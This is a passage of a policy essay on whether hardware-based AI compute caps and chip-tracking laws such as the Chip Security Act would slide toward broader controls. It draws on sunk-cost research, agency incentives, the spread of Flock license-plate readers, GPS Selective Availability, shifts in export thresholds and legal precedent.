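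When Foster spoke to Reuters in 2025, he already wanted regulators to track the chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the Chip Security Act as requiring only the location check, and in mid-November 2026 the Senate was still considering whether to include the act in a defense bill. The tracking system does not exist, so it cannot have caused Foster's support for licensing. The dates therefore suggest that this is not a slippery slope in progress, though an opponent might see it as one. Such a system could still win over some of his colleagues by giving them working servers, a list of chips and a few years' experience. Volokh thinks it can be reasonable to look harder at a modest proposal when its backers also favor a broader one, and Foster has been open about favoring both.

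## Sunk investment and the search for new uses

People often predict that control equipment will attract new uses because nobody likes to waste what they have paid for. The prediction usually conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The least controversial claim is that a sensible person ignores money already spent. This is the condition v > r again, and Volokh's voters were rational to apply it to the street cameras.

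The sunk-cost fallacy is a mistake about the same money. People who commit it treat spending they cannot recover as a reason to carry on. They support B if

v + j > r,

where j is what it is worth to them to make the earlier purchase look sensible. So they may support a B that is worth less than it costs to run.

Organizations can favor expanding a system out of self-interest, without making any mistake. The agency that runs it gets staff and a budget, and the company that supplies it gets customers. Both can gain from an expansion that is bad value for the public, because someone else pays for it.

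Two hypothetical cases show how these differ. If the equipment had been a gift, a new use would still be cheap and the operator would still want to grow, but nobody would have any spending to justify. If the operator's budget stayed the same however much people used the system, the organizational interest would mostly disappear, while the low running cost and any wish to justify the purchase would remain.

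### How strong is the sunk-cost fallacy?

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer studied 60 people who bought the same season tickets at a university theater. Some paid the full $15, while others, chosen at random, got a discount of $2 or $7. Those who paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays on average, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. Attendance did not differ significantly in the second half of the season.

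Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running a company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor was already selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 85 percent said they would spend the last million, compared with only 17 percent when it had spent nothing.

Personal responsibility seems to matter too. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw gave business students $20 million of imaginary research money to divide between two divisions of a company. Students who had earlier backed one division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups gave less than $10 million on average.

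The effect is less reliable than these results suggest. Friedman and colleagues looked for it in a computer game where players paid to reach an island and then hunted for treasure (*Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, 2007). The amount paid had only a small and inconsistent effect on how long players stayed, though rationally it should have had none.

Another limitation is that most of these experiments test whether people persist with a failing project, not whether they find a new purpose for a working one. The theater ticket experiment is the closest match because the buyers were deciding how much to use something they already owned, and in that experiment the effect faded within months.

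It's unclear who would commit the sunk cost fallacy over a compute cap. The chip owners would have paid for most of the hardware, but they wouldn't want further restrictions just to get their money's worth. The officials who championed the cap are likelier to commit it. If the cap achieved little, they might look for other uses for it to justify their decision. Their successors would have less reason to do so.

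### Agencies that want to grow, and agencies that don't

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic account of organizational interest in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Pay, prestige and promotion tend to rise with an agency's budget, so he modeled the head of an agency as trying to maximize that budget.

Agencies do not always seek more work. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that they often care more about autonomy than size, and that they turn down work likely to bring them rivals, scandal or blame. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, resisted taking on drug enforcement. If Wilson is right, we should expect agencies to expand into easy, popular tasks and avoid messy ones.

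### License-plate readers

Automated license-plate readers are roadside cameras that photograph every passing car, convert the plate to text and store it with the time and place. American police forces bought them to find stolen cars and solve local crimes. The largest supplier, Flock Safety, lets its customers search the records from one another's cameras. A police department can join Flock's national lookup by ticking one box, but it has to share its own data in return.

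Use of the network soon spread beyond local police investigating ordinary crime. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were running searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, which had no contract with Flock. According to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*, local and state police made more than 4,000 immigration-related searches between June 2024 and early May 2025. The records came from a police department in Illinois, where the law already prohibited using plate data for immigration enforcement.

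Border Patrol also searched the system directly. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study from the University of Washington, found thousands of Border Patrol searches in the records of Washington State police departments between May and August 2025. At least eight local agencies had deliberately shared their data with Border Patrol, but it also searched the data of at least ten others without their explicit authorization.

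The digital-rights group EFF (2025) obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran a combined total of hundreds of searches connected with protests. These were fewer than one in 10,000 of all searches, but the true number could be much higher, because agencies gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation", for about a fifth of all searches.

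Other uses were more mundane. EFF found that one Georgia school district's police force made more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These checks made up over half of the force's searches. Officers at 26 agencies used the network to follow up noise complaints.

Flock introduced safeguards in 2025, but they still allowed a wide range of searches. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife police, who usually handle conservation and boating, made 38 searches for immigration reasons, each covering more than 5,000 camera networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

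This is clearly function creep, but much of it is poor evidence for either the sunk-cost fallacy or organizational interest. The wildlife officers had not paid for cameras in Indiana, so they had no purchase to justify, and their jobs did not depend on Flock's growth. The governor had given them immigration powers and a search took them almost no effort, which explains their behavior well enough.

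Organizational interest is easier to see in how the network grew. In 2023, the Texas legislature unanimously added $1 to the annual cost of car insurance to fight the theft of catalytic converters. The law did not mention plate readers. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the small state agency that received the money had put at least $30 million into Flock cameras, enough for at least 3,200. When the agency asked police forces what they wanted, plate readers were by far the most popular answer. Its chair, Miguel Rodriguez, hoped to "cover the entire state". When some cities refused the cameras, Rodriguez suggested putting them on state land beside the roads, where, he said, "there's nothing that they can tell us".

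The state senator who wrote the law said she had been thinking of more police officers. The agency can reply that the cameras worked: it reported that 62,000 searches in 2025 had helped to clear about 1,660 cases of catalytic converter theft. The agency also received income from the insurance fee whether or not it bought cameras, so officials weren't simply protecting their budget. Rodriguez may just have believed in the technology. But for someone worried about expansion, an agency whose leaders believe in the technology may be as much of a problem as one that wants more money.

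Flock's interest is more straightforward, because it earns money from each camera and each added camera makes its network more valuable to every customer. It gave federal agencies trial access, presumably to win them as customers. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One police department said it had not known it was sharing data with the agency. Flock then paused all its federal trials.

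### Limits and cancellations

The backlash led both Flock and lawmakers to restrict use of the cameras. 404 Media reported that Flock had stopped agencies elsewhere from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia. In March 2026, Washington State adopted a law that limits storage to 21 days and bars public agencies from using the cameras for immigration enforcement. The law took effect immediately, and OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) quoted Flock as saying it had already begun to apply the 21-day limit. At least 23 other states had regulated plate readers since 2007, according to GovTech (2026).

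In August, Flock announced broader changes. The company would cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, require a case number for each search, and let cities choose which types of offense outside agencies could search for (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). The American Civil Liberties Union thought the shorter storage period could be a step forward, but called the rest "retreads" of inadequate measures.

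Between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026, 284 local governments canceled or did not renew plate-reader contracts, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over the cameras. TechSpot put the number for August 2026 alone at 90, four times as many as in July. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off the city's cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), an article on the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

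State governments sped this up. At the end of August, the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from funding Flock cameras, and Florida ordered all plate readers removed from land beside state highways within 30 days. Dallas then announced that it would cancel 321 cameras that had depended on state grants (Washington Examiner, *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding*, 2026). But EFF (2026) pointed out that Texas cities could still buy cameras with local, federal or private money, and that Florida's order did not apply to city streets or county roads.

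About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock's products, so if each of the 284 governments that cancelled accounts for one agency, only about 4 percent have left. Even so, that is far more than a slippery slope argument based on sunk investment would lead us to expect. El Paso's council voted unanimously to shut down the city's 150 cameras, which state grants had paid for in full, and to require its own approval for any new ones. A county in Minnesota called its contract "easy money to cut".

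The contracts probably made it easier for cities to leave. Cities typically pay for the service year by year, so they have little sunk investment, and each renewal gives opponents a date to organize around. A shared network can also lose value as quickly as it gained it. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the cameras had become "less useful" now that other governments were leaving.

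### Two controls that their holders gave up

Governments and companies have sometimes withdrawn a working control altogether. The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS with a feature called Selective Availability, which deliberately added errors to the civilian signal to stop enemies from using GPS to guide weapons. An ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 meters, while military receivers could remove the errors with secret keys.

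The feature soon became a nuisance to the government itself. During the Gulf War, the military turned it off because many American troops were carrying civilian receivers. The Coast Guard built stations that broadcast corrections to ships, so one part of the government was paying to undo what another part was doing. In 1996, President Clinton announced that he intended to end it within ten years, and he switched it off in May 2000. By then the military could deny the signal in one region without degrading it elsewhere.

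The satellites still had the feature, so a later president could have turned it back on. In 2007, the government decided to leave it out of the next generation, which made the change permanent for those satellites.

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining lasted less than two years. In early 2021, miners were buying up graphics cards intended for video games because the cards were also good at mining the currency Ethereum. Nvidia released a card that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, and within three months it had extended the limiter to newly made cards of three more models. It also launched separate processors for miners, which brought in about $550 million over the following year.

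Early on, Nvidia accidentally published software that disabled the limiter on some cards, and by May 2022 a mining company had found a way to bypass it completely. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Users reported the next month that a new Nvidia driver had removed the limiter.

| Control | Who held it | Who bore the cost | Who gained from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
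| Selective Availability | The president and the military | Civilian users, and agencies that had to correct the errors | The same users and agencies, and makers of receivers |
| Mining limiter | Nvidia | Miners, who got slower cards | Almost nobody by late 2022, as mining Ethereum had ended |
| Plate readers | Police forces, with Flock running the network | Taxpayers, and the drivers it recorded | Drivers, each by a small amount |

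Businesses and powerful government agencies were among those who wanted the GPS control removed, and the military had a substitute it preferred. The reason for the limiter disappeared. No large group of people depended on either control for their living. Nvidia's special processors for miners were the closest thing to a business that depended on one, but their sales had collapsed before the limiter was removed.

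These cases show that a control built into hardware can disappear when its holder no longer benefits from it. They should give opponents of a cap only limited reassurance, though. The military gave up a crude control partly because it had a more precise one, and Nvidia widened its limiter for as long as it had a commercial reason to.

### Who would have a stake in a compute cap?

A cap that works through operating licenses needs an agency to issue them. If fees from license holders funded the agency, lowering the threshold would increase its income and staff, since more developers would have to apply. The agency would therefore have more interest in this expansion than in any other. Policing the purposes of research would be less attractive because it would involve unreliable software, angry scientists and public mistakes, the kind of work that Wilson says agencies try to avoid. An agency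 that only maintained one threshold for every chip would need fewer staff and have less to gain from growth.

Chipmakers have reasons both to oppose and to support hardware that caps training. Nvidia has publicly objected to built-in disabling devices, and any restriction on training could reduce demand for its chips. But O'Gara and colleagues note that companies could use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia sells cheaper chips for gaming and more expensive ones for data centers, and some customers have breached its terms by connecting large numbers of gaming chips to train AI. The mining limiter was a similar attempt to separate two groups of customers. It failed partly because it was easy to bypass, and a secure enclosure built to enforce a cap would be much harder to defeat. Chipmakers could also accept the hardware in order to sell to more countries, if governments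 trusted it enough to relax export controls.

Companies that check compliance have the simplest interest, because a legal requirement creates demand for what they sell. In June 2026, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act and its location checks. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, they argued that the act would close important gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) describes the letter as endorsing mandatory tracking.

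GeoComply, which sells location checks and has software on more than 200 million devices, had made a similar case in February, in a paper also called *The Chip Security Act* that it published with an advocacy group, the American Security Fund. They predicted that if Chinese laboratories made further advances with American chips, Congress would want stricter export controls, which would "bolster the need for location verification". They may well be right, but GeoComply also has a commercial interest in that outcome.

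These companies were asking for a first mandate, which does not exist yet, so this is not evidence that an existing control system has created a lobby for its own expansion. They also wanted location checks, which do not cap compute. But after a mandate, similar companies would have steady income from it, working relationships with the officials in charge and a product they could adapt to further rules. They would very likely suggest such rules eventually.

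They would face stronger opponents than Flock did. A driver loses a little privacy to a plate reader and has to organize thousands of neighbors to do anything about it. The owners of the largest AI data centers are among the richest companies in the world and would notice a lower cap at once. The chip industry is already resisting the bill, which is a smaller step. The chipmakers' association, CCIA (an association of computer and communications companies) and other trade groups urged a House committee to reconsider it, saying it would authorize "untested technology requirements".

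How strongly large developers would resist an expansion depends on its form. If one threshold applies to everyone, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^24 operations restricts the largest developers too, so they would have reason to object. If an agency licenses approved companies, those companies might not mind a rule that makes it harder for newcomers to get licensed. The argument from organizational interest is therefore weaker against a uniform cap than against a licensing system, where the agency and established license holders could both gain from an expansion.

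### Chips wear out faster than agencies

AI chips become outdated so quickly that much of the investment in any one generation of capped chips would soon stop mattering. Most of the money would go into these short-lived chips rather than into developing the capping mechanism. If the mechanism added 1 percent to the cost of a $10 billion data center, that would be $100 million, as much as Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for developing a working version.

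People would want to get full value from a particular set of chips for only a few years, so the sunk-cost fallacy would have considerably less influence, especially if it fades as quickly as it did with the theater tickets.

It weakens organizational interest much less. The designs, signing keys, location servers, register of owners, agency staff and verification companies' contracts would all carry over from one generation of chips to the next. Each new generation could even benefit the agency's staff and the verification companies, because it would need testing and certifying.

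Frequent chip replacement would give opponents regular chances to remove the mechanism only if each replacement required a new decision. A city's camera contract ends unless the city renews it, but a law requiring the mechanism in all new chips would stay in force until a legislature repealed it, so manufacturers would keep building it in.

If a government decided to remove the capping mechanism, the short life of the chips would make that easier. The first GPS satellite without Selective Availability went into orbit in 2018, 18 years after President Clinton switched the feature off, and older satellites that still had it remained in service. Chips without a capping mechanism could replace capped chips at the frontier much sooner, within about four years of going on sale, at the rate Petrie and Aarne estimate.

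## Shifted baselines

Cheap enforcement and an agency that wants to grow can lead to a harsher rule even if nobody's opinion of it has improved. A first step can also change those opinions. Someone who would find a cap of 10^24 operations outrageous today might accept it after living with a cap of 10^26 for ten years. Volokh calls these attitude-altering slippery slopes. In the street camera example, by contrast, the decisive voters had wanted the second step all along and were only waiting for its cost to fall.

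### How a law can change minds

Most people have no time to work out whether a compute cap is wise, so they look for easy clues, such as the cap already being law. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. It adds a lot of support for a lower cap if voters conclude from the existing law that governments are entitled to ration computing, but little if they conclude that very large training runs are dangerous.

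Research on marriage law suggests that such effects are real but uneven. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes hardly changed. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analyzed about a million responses collected over 12 years and found that antigay bias fell faster in states that had legalized same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states where the federal ruling imposed it. If chips are similar, a cap that a legislature adopts after open debate would shift opinion more than one imposed through a treaty or a chipmaker's firmware, and the imposed cap might provoke a backlash. The effect on the general public would probably be small either way, because few people will ever come across a compute cap, although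 legislators' staff, regulators and engineers would deal with one every week.

People also let small changes pass, because objecting takes time and risks making them look petty or extreme. Suppose a government wanted to lower a cap from 10^26 to 10^24 operations. It could do so in ten steps, each cutting the limit by 37 percent, and few people outside the industry would pay attention to any one of them. Developers already working at the limit would notice every step, since each would take away more than a third of their largest permitted run. Small steps would therefore mainly reduce objections from people outside the industry.

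Volokh suggests that people who take this risk seriously might adopt a rebuttable presumption against even small restrictions in areas they care about, accepting them only when the benefits are great. People who do this will block some measures that would have gone no further than their supporters promised.

People also tend to favor the middle option. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 one, and half chose each. When a second group could also choose a $470 camera, 57 percent took the $240 model and 22 percent took the $170 one. Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share preferring the $240 model rose from 50 to 72 percent, although neither camera had changed.

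Before any cap exists, the options might be no rule, a reporting duty and a cap at 10^26, which makes the cap the extreme choice. Once the cap is in force and someone proposes 10^24, a cap of 10^25 becomes the compromise. But the same bias toward the middle option can protect the original cap if people still see repeal as a serious option, because 10^26 then falls between having no cap and a cap of 10^24.

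### Finnish wildlife and the edges of categories

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) proposes that many slippery slopes arise from how people categorize things. People decide whether a new case belongs in a category partly by comparing it with cases already there, so admitting a borderline case makes the next one look more like a member. If you learn that a 10-kilogram dog counts as underweight, you will probably say the same of a 10.5-kilogram dog.

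*The Slippery Slope Argument*, a 2006 conference paper by the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, describes an early test. They told 60 psychology students at Cardiff University that Finland bans development in places with an unusually high number of large animal species. They said the government had refused this protection to places with 114 and 149 species and granted it to places with 224 and 259. Thirty of the students then had to decide whether to protect a place with 179 species.

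The experimenters told students about one more place the government had protected, and varied how many species it had. When it had 194 species, 11 of 15 students chose to protect the place with 179. When it had 218, none of the other 15 did.

The remaining 30 students rated how convincing they found a slippery slope argument based on the same numbers. In it, a housing association opposed protecting the extra place because the place with 179 species would be next. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave it an average of 4.0 when the extra place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They therefore found the argument more convincing in the case where the other groups' decisions showed that slippage was more likely.

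In *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner (2008) extended the result with two experiments. In the first, 40 students decided twice whether to protect the place with 179 species, once after seeing the place with 218 species protected and again after seeing the one with 194 protected. A minority said yes the first time and half said yes the second time, so the same person can change an answer within minutes. The second experiment used crimes instead of species counts. It asked 52 students about an island that punishes every crime with either less than 20 years in prison or at least 20. They rated the argument that leniency toward one kind of assault would lead to leniency toward assault with a gun. They gave it 5.0 out of 10 when the first crime was assault with a knife, and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon.

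The 2011 article added a correlational experiment, in which participants found a slippery slope argument stronger the more confident they were about the corresponding category judgment. This relationship depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were. Corner and colleagues concluded that many slippery slope arguments may have an objective basis in how people categorize.

These were small groups of students with nothing at stake, and their answers to a puzzle do not tell us how opinion changes over years of living under a law. The wildlife result is also hard to apply to compute caps, because the students were sensibly using examples to guess a rule that nobody had told them. Treating the new place like the known place with the closest number of species is enough to reproduce the result. The number 179 is 15 away from 194 and 30 away from 149, so the student protects the new place.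 With 218 in place of 194, the closest known place is the one with 149, which the government refused to protect, so the student refuses too. If the Finnish government had published a cutoff of 190 species, the students would have had nothing to guess.

A compute cap has a published cutoff. Permitting or forbidding one training run cannot make it less clear whether another exceeds 10^26 operations, though it may influence where people think the cutoff should be. The experiments are more worrying for the vaguer terms that tend to accompany a cap, such as "advanced chip", "frontier developer" or "suspicious workload", because officials apply them case by case and each decision becomes an example for the next.

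Later researchers have looked more at who believes slippery slope arguments. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Conservatives consistently rated the arguments as more logical than liberals did, which the paper attributes to a greater reliance on intuition. The first four studies used arguments about everyday matters such as breaking a diet, and people with extreme views did not reliably differ from moderates. In one of these studies, 251 people estimated how likely the chain of events really was, and conservatives gave higher estimates. The estimate seems to depend partly on the person making it, which is a reason to distrust your own sense of how likely B is, though it doesn't bear on whether slopes exist.

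### The Chip Security Act, version by version

The successive drafts of the Chip Security Act show which way opinion moved in a real dispute over chip controls. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, so the drafts are not evidence of what people would come to accept after living under the law.

Members of both houses introduced the bill in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require every covered chip to have a location-checking mechanism before export. Commerce would also study further measures. The list of these alarmed opponents, and it included ways to verify a chip's workload (what it is computing) and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce had to mandate any of these mechanisms it judged appropriate.

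By July, a redraft had softened the bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), periodic physical audits would count as a chip security mechanism, and so would certifications from an American company that kept control of its chips. The deadline doubled to a year. Commerce could limit the rules to chips marketed for AI data centers. The study would now look for ways to stop diversion of chips, rather than their unauthorized "use, access, or exploitation". Judging by the list's new numbering, the drafters also removed the items on workloads and functionality. Under a new clause, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (a location lock) or location-checking hardware.

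Two features of the July draft support the opposite conclusion. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. It would also have to review new security mechanisms every year for several years and consider adding them to the requirements. That review should trouble anyone worried about small changes more than the study does, because Commerce would regularly have to decide whether to make a modest addition.

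The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares it with the original and quotes the text at length, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. The new version kept audits as one of the options and gave Commerce two years to finish the study instead of one. After that, Commerce "may" require the improved mechanisms, where the 2025 wording was "shall", and it could take another two years to do so. If Commerce acted, the stricter requirements might still arrive four years after the bill became law.

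Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That seems likely, and the same pressure would also explain the audits, since an inspector can count chips without any change to their firmware. The clause on kill switches looks like a response to the objection Nvidia was making loudly in the summer of 2025.

Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to attach three China-focused export-control measures to it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Chip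 Security Act was still under negotiation in November. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the first time for a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cited Politico. His endorsement made it more likely, but not certain, that the final package would include the measures committee members wanted.

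Chip controls drew fierce objections in 2025, but by the end of 2026 an important committee chair had come to support them. This could be a sign of a shifting baseline. However, the location bill had become much milder in the meantime, so the new support may reflect changes to the bill more than changes in the doubters' views.

### From a study to a kill switch

Opponents feared that studying ways to modify a smuggled chip would lead to a kill switch in every exported chip. Their case against the May 2025 text was stronger than its supporters acknowledged. Commerce would have studied the options and then had to impose whichever ones a single official judged appropriate, without another vote in Congress.

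That judgment might well have gone against a kill switch. The study had to consider each method's cost, whether it would slow chips down, how easily someone could defeat it and whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities. Commerce could have weighed Nvidia's complaint that such switches create single points of failure. The opponents' argument held only if the study found a kill switch workable and an official wanted one. Both were possible, but commissioning a study did not ensure either.

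The later versions make the step harder. Commerce would no longer have to impose anything, and the item about functionality seems to be gone. Commerce would still have discretion, because the July draft kept a general category for any other method it considered appropriate, and the draft's clause on kill switches does not forbid them. A determined official could try to use that discretion, but would have to explain why Congress had considered the idea and removed it.

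This danger came from a delegated power and depended very little on people getting used to it. Better drafting can therefore address much of it, which it could not do if the problem were a gradual change in public opinion.

### Do thresholds drift down?

If people get used to controls and then accept tighter ones, numerical limits on computing should tend to fall. The record is mixed, and in the longest-running example the limits rose.

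| Rule | First number | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US limit on computers sold to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia | 7,000 million operations a second (1996) | Rose to 190,000 million by 2002 |
| US limit on AI chips sold to China | Performance score of 4,800, with fast connections (2022) | Reached some chips scoring 1,600 from 2023, then eased in 2026 for many above 4,800 |
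| US duty to report large training runs | 10^26 FLOP (2023) | Never changed, and revoked in January 2025 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (2024) | Still 10^25 |

In the 1990s, the United States required a license to export computers above a certain speed to about 50 countries that it considered risky. The limit annoyed manufacturers and soon caught ordinary computers, and it did not come to seem normal. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop machine by surrounding it with tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Presidents Clinton and Bush announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002, which together raised the limit for civilian buyers 27-fold. They did this even though a 1997 law required the president to justify any increase in a related notification threshold and then wait 180 days. Congress's auditors complained that the justification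 for the 2002 increase was inadequate, but the increase went ahead.

The government first tightened its 2022 rule on AI chips. Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just within the rule by slowing the connections between them, so in October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections and added a test for performance relative to chip area. Officials were responding to evasion, and they would have had the same reason to act if nobody's attitude had changed. In January 2026 the government loosened the policy and began to consider license applications case by case for chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit.

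The 10^26 reporting requirement in President Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, and it let the Commerce Department revise the 10^26 figure. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports based on the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect. California used 10^26 again in a 2025 law on AI transparency.

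The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk unless the developer can rebut this. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states can veto the change. It can also extend the rule without changing the threshold, by designating a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission's draft guidance in April 2025 suggested a separate threshold of 10^22 FLOP of training compute for counting a model as "general-purpose" at all, and the final version in July raised this to 10^23.

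None of these rules is a hard cap, and four examples are too few to generalize from. But officials do raise thresholds when commercial pressure is strong enough, and a leak prompted the one clear tightening.

There is a way for a limit to become stricter without anyone lowering it. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, only a handful of models were above it. By mid-2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30. If training runs go on growing fourfold a year, a developer whose runs are a hundredth the size of the largest will reach today's frontier in about 3.3 years, because 4^3.3 is roughly 100. So a fixed cap of 10^26 that at first restricted only the leaders would by then restrict developers of that size as well. For them, leaving the number alone would have much the same effect as cutting it to 10^24 today. (More efficient training pulls the other way,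 since it lets developers do more under the same number.)

The psychological mechanisms apply better to this kind of drift than to an open proposal to lower the cap. Nobody has to vote for the drift, each year's change is small, and the people it newly affects are not yet organized. The written limit looks as moderate as it always did. Someone who fears that a cap will spread to small developers has at least as much reason to worry about a legislature that never revisits the cap as about one that wants to lower it.

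### A slope with a published map

Petrie and colleagues published the path they hope for in a 2025 report commissioned by a British government research agency. It runs from theft protection to export requirements to international checks on training runs. The first physical protection might be little more than locks, seals and cameras. Companies that met the export requirements would gain access to new markets. The international checks would start with leading developers' data centers, then extend to other data centers in case those developers were running secret side projects. Eventually an international body would oversee a permanent version of these checks, with a register of powerful chips and monitoring of the factories that make them.

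Petrie and colleagues also recommend that governments create early demand by writing security features into export rules, data-center standards and public purchasing. People would first accept the equipment as protection against thieves, and governments would later propose only to extend a system already running in many places.

The plan is some evidence of a slope, because it shows that well-informed people regard the early stages as useful preparation for the later ones, providing working equipment, experience and trust. It is much weaker evidence that the sequence will happen, because Petrie and colleagues control none of the decisions in it. The export requirement relied on American rules from January 2025 that would have imposed strict security on some foreign data centers. In May 2025, a month after the report came out, the Commerce Department announced that it was scrapping those rules.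 The international regime depends on governments becoming frightened of AI, and Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely otherwise. If governments do become that frightened, their fear may explain more of B than the chips do.

Publishing the plan answers the charge of concealment. Koops's definition of function creep requires that people fail to perceive a change as a change in kind, which is less likely when the designers have described the later purpose in print. Opponents can object before the chips spread, and legislators can write limits into any export requirement. But a slippery slope is still possible when the plan is public. Few of the people who buy secure chips to protect their models will have read the report, and small-change tolerance affects even people who could have looked up the plan but didn't.

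A supporter who asks for something in A because it would help with B is a more telling sign than a published plan. Rehman, who wants an international treaty to pause AI development, argues that the Chip Security Act should require Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, which the bill only allows. One reason Rehman gives is that the record could be very useful for verifying a treaty later. The record would also help catch smugglers, so it may be worth having anyway. Legislators who want only to curb smuggling could limit who may use the record and how long Commerce may keep it.

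## Precedent in courts, politics and other countries

People who want a new restriction often point to an old one that resembles it, and critics of the old one then complain that it set a precedent, which can mean several things. A court may have to follow an earlier ruling, or an agency may read an existing statute as covering a new technology. Companies or voters may object that a rule applies to one group but not to a similar one. A foreign government may copy a measure, or cite it when criticized for its own.

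These forms of precedent differ greatly in force. A lower court must follow a binding ruling even if the judge dislikes it. An agency can follow a precedent only if a statute leaves it room to do so and, usually, a court agrees. Foreign examples and demands for equal treatment can only persuade. Critics of AI chip controls mostly worry about foreign examples, but the best-documented cases come from courts and agencies.

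### From films to watches

Volokh distinguishes following a precedent from extending it. If a court upholds a ban on racial slurs because insults contribute little to political debate, a lower court might feel bound to uphold bans on profanity and flag burning, since the same reason covers them. Volokh thinks this is a weak objection to the first ruling, because its supporters can ask the court to rely on a narrower reason. Later judges who are not bound by the ruling may still extend it because they find the narrower reason unconvincing, and this is much harder to prevent. A judge can write that the decision should not lead to a further restriction, but later judges who prefer that restriction may take little notice.

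The British case over counterfeit Cartier watches was an extension of this kind. In 2014 Richemont, which owns Cartier and Montblanc, asked the High Court to make the five largest internet providers block six websites that sold fakes. Trademark law has no equivalent of the copyright section that the film studios had used in the Newzbin2 case, and the providers argued that Parliament had created this power only for copyright.

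Mr Justice Arnold, who had also decided Newzbin2, ruled against them. He relied on the court's general power to grant an injunction whenever it is just and convenient, read in light of a European directive on enforcing intellectual property. He adapted the conditions he had applied in copyright cases. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2016.

Newzbin2 did not require Arnold to do this, and Richemont could have brought its claim without the earlier case because the directive dated from 2004. But after three years of copyright orders, he had a tested set of conditions and evidence about how well blocking worked and what it cost, and the providers already had the equipment.

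The extension came with new limits. Arnold decided that such orders should normally expire unless renewed. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that trademark owners must pay providers' costs of carrying out an order, whereas BT had paid its own in Newzbin2. In the cost model, the party seeking B now had to bear some of r.

### From telephones to broadband

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with a court order. The act exempts "information services", which then included email, but it lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) add any transmission service that has replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, if the commission finds that adding it is in the public interest.

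The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to use this power in March 2004. In August 2005 the commission extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, even though it was classifying broadband as an information service under a different statute. Universities and others sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the extension two to one in 2006, deferring to the commission's reading of the act. The universities kept an exemption for their private networks.

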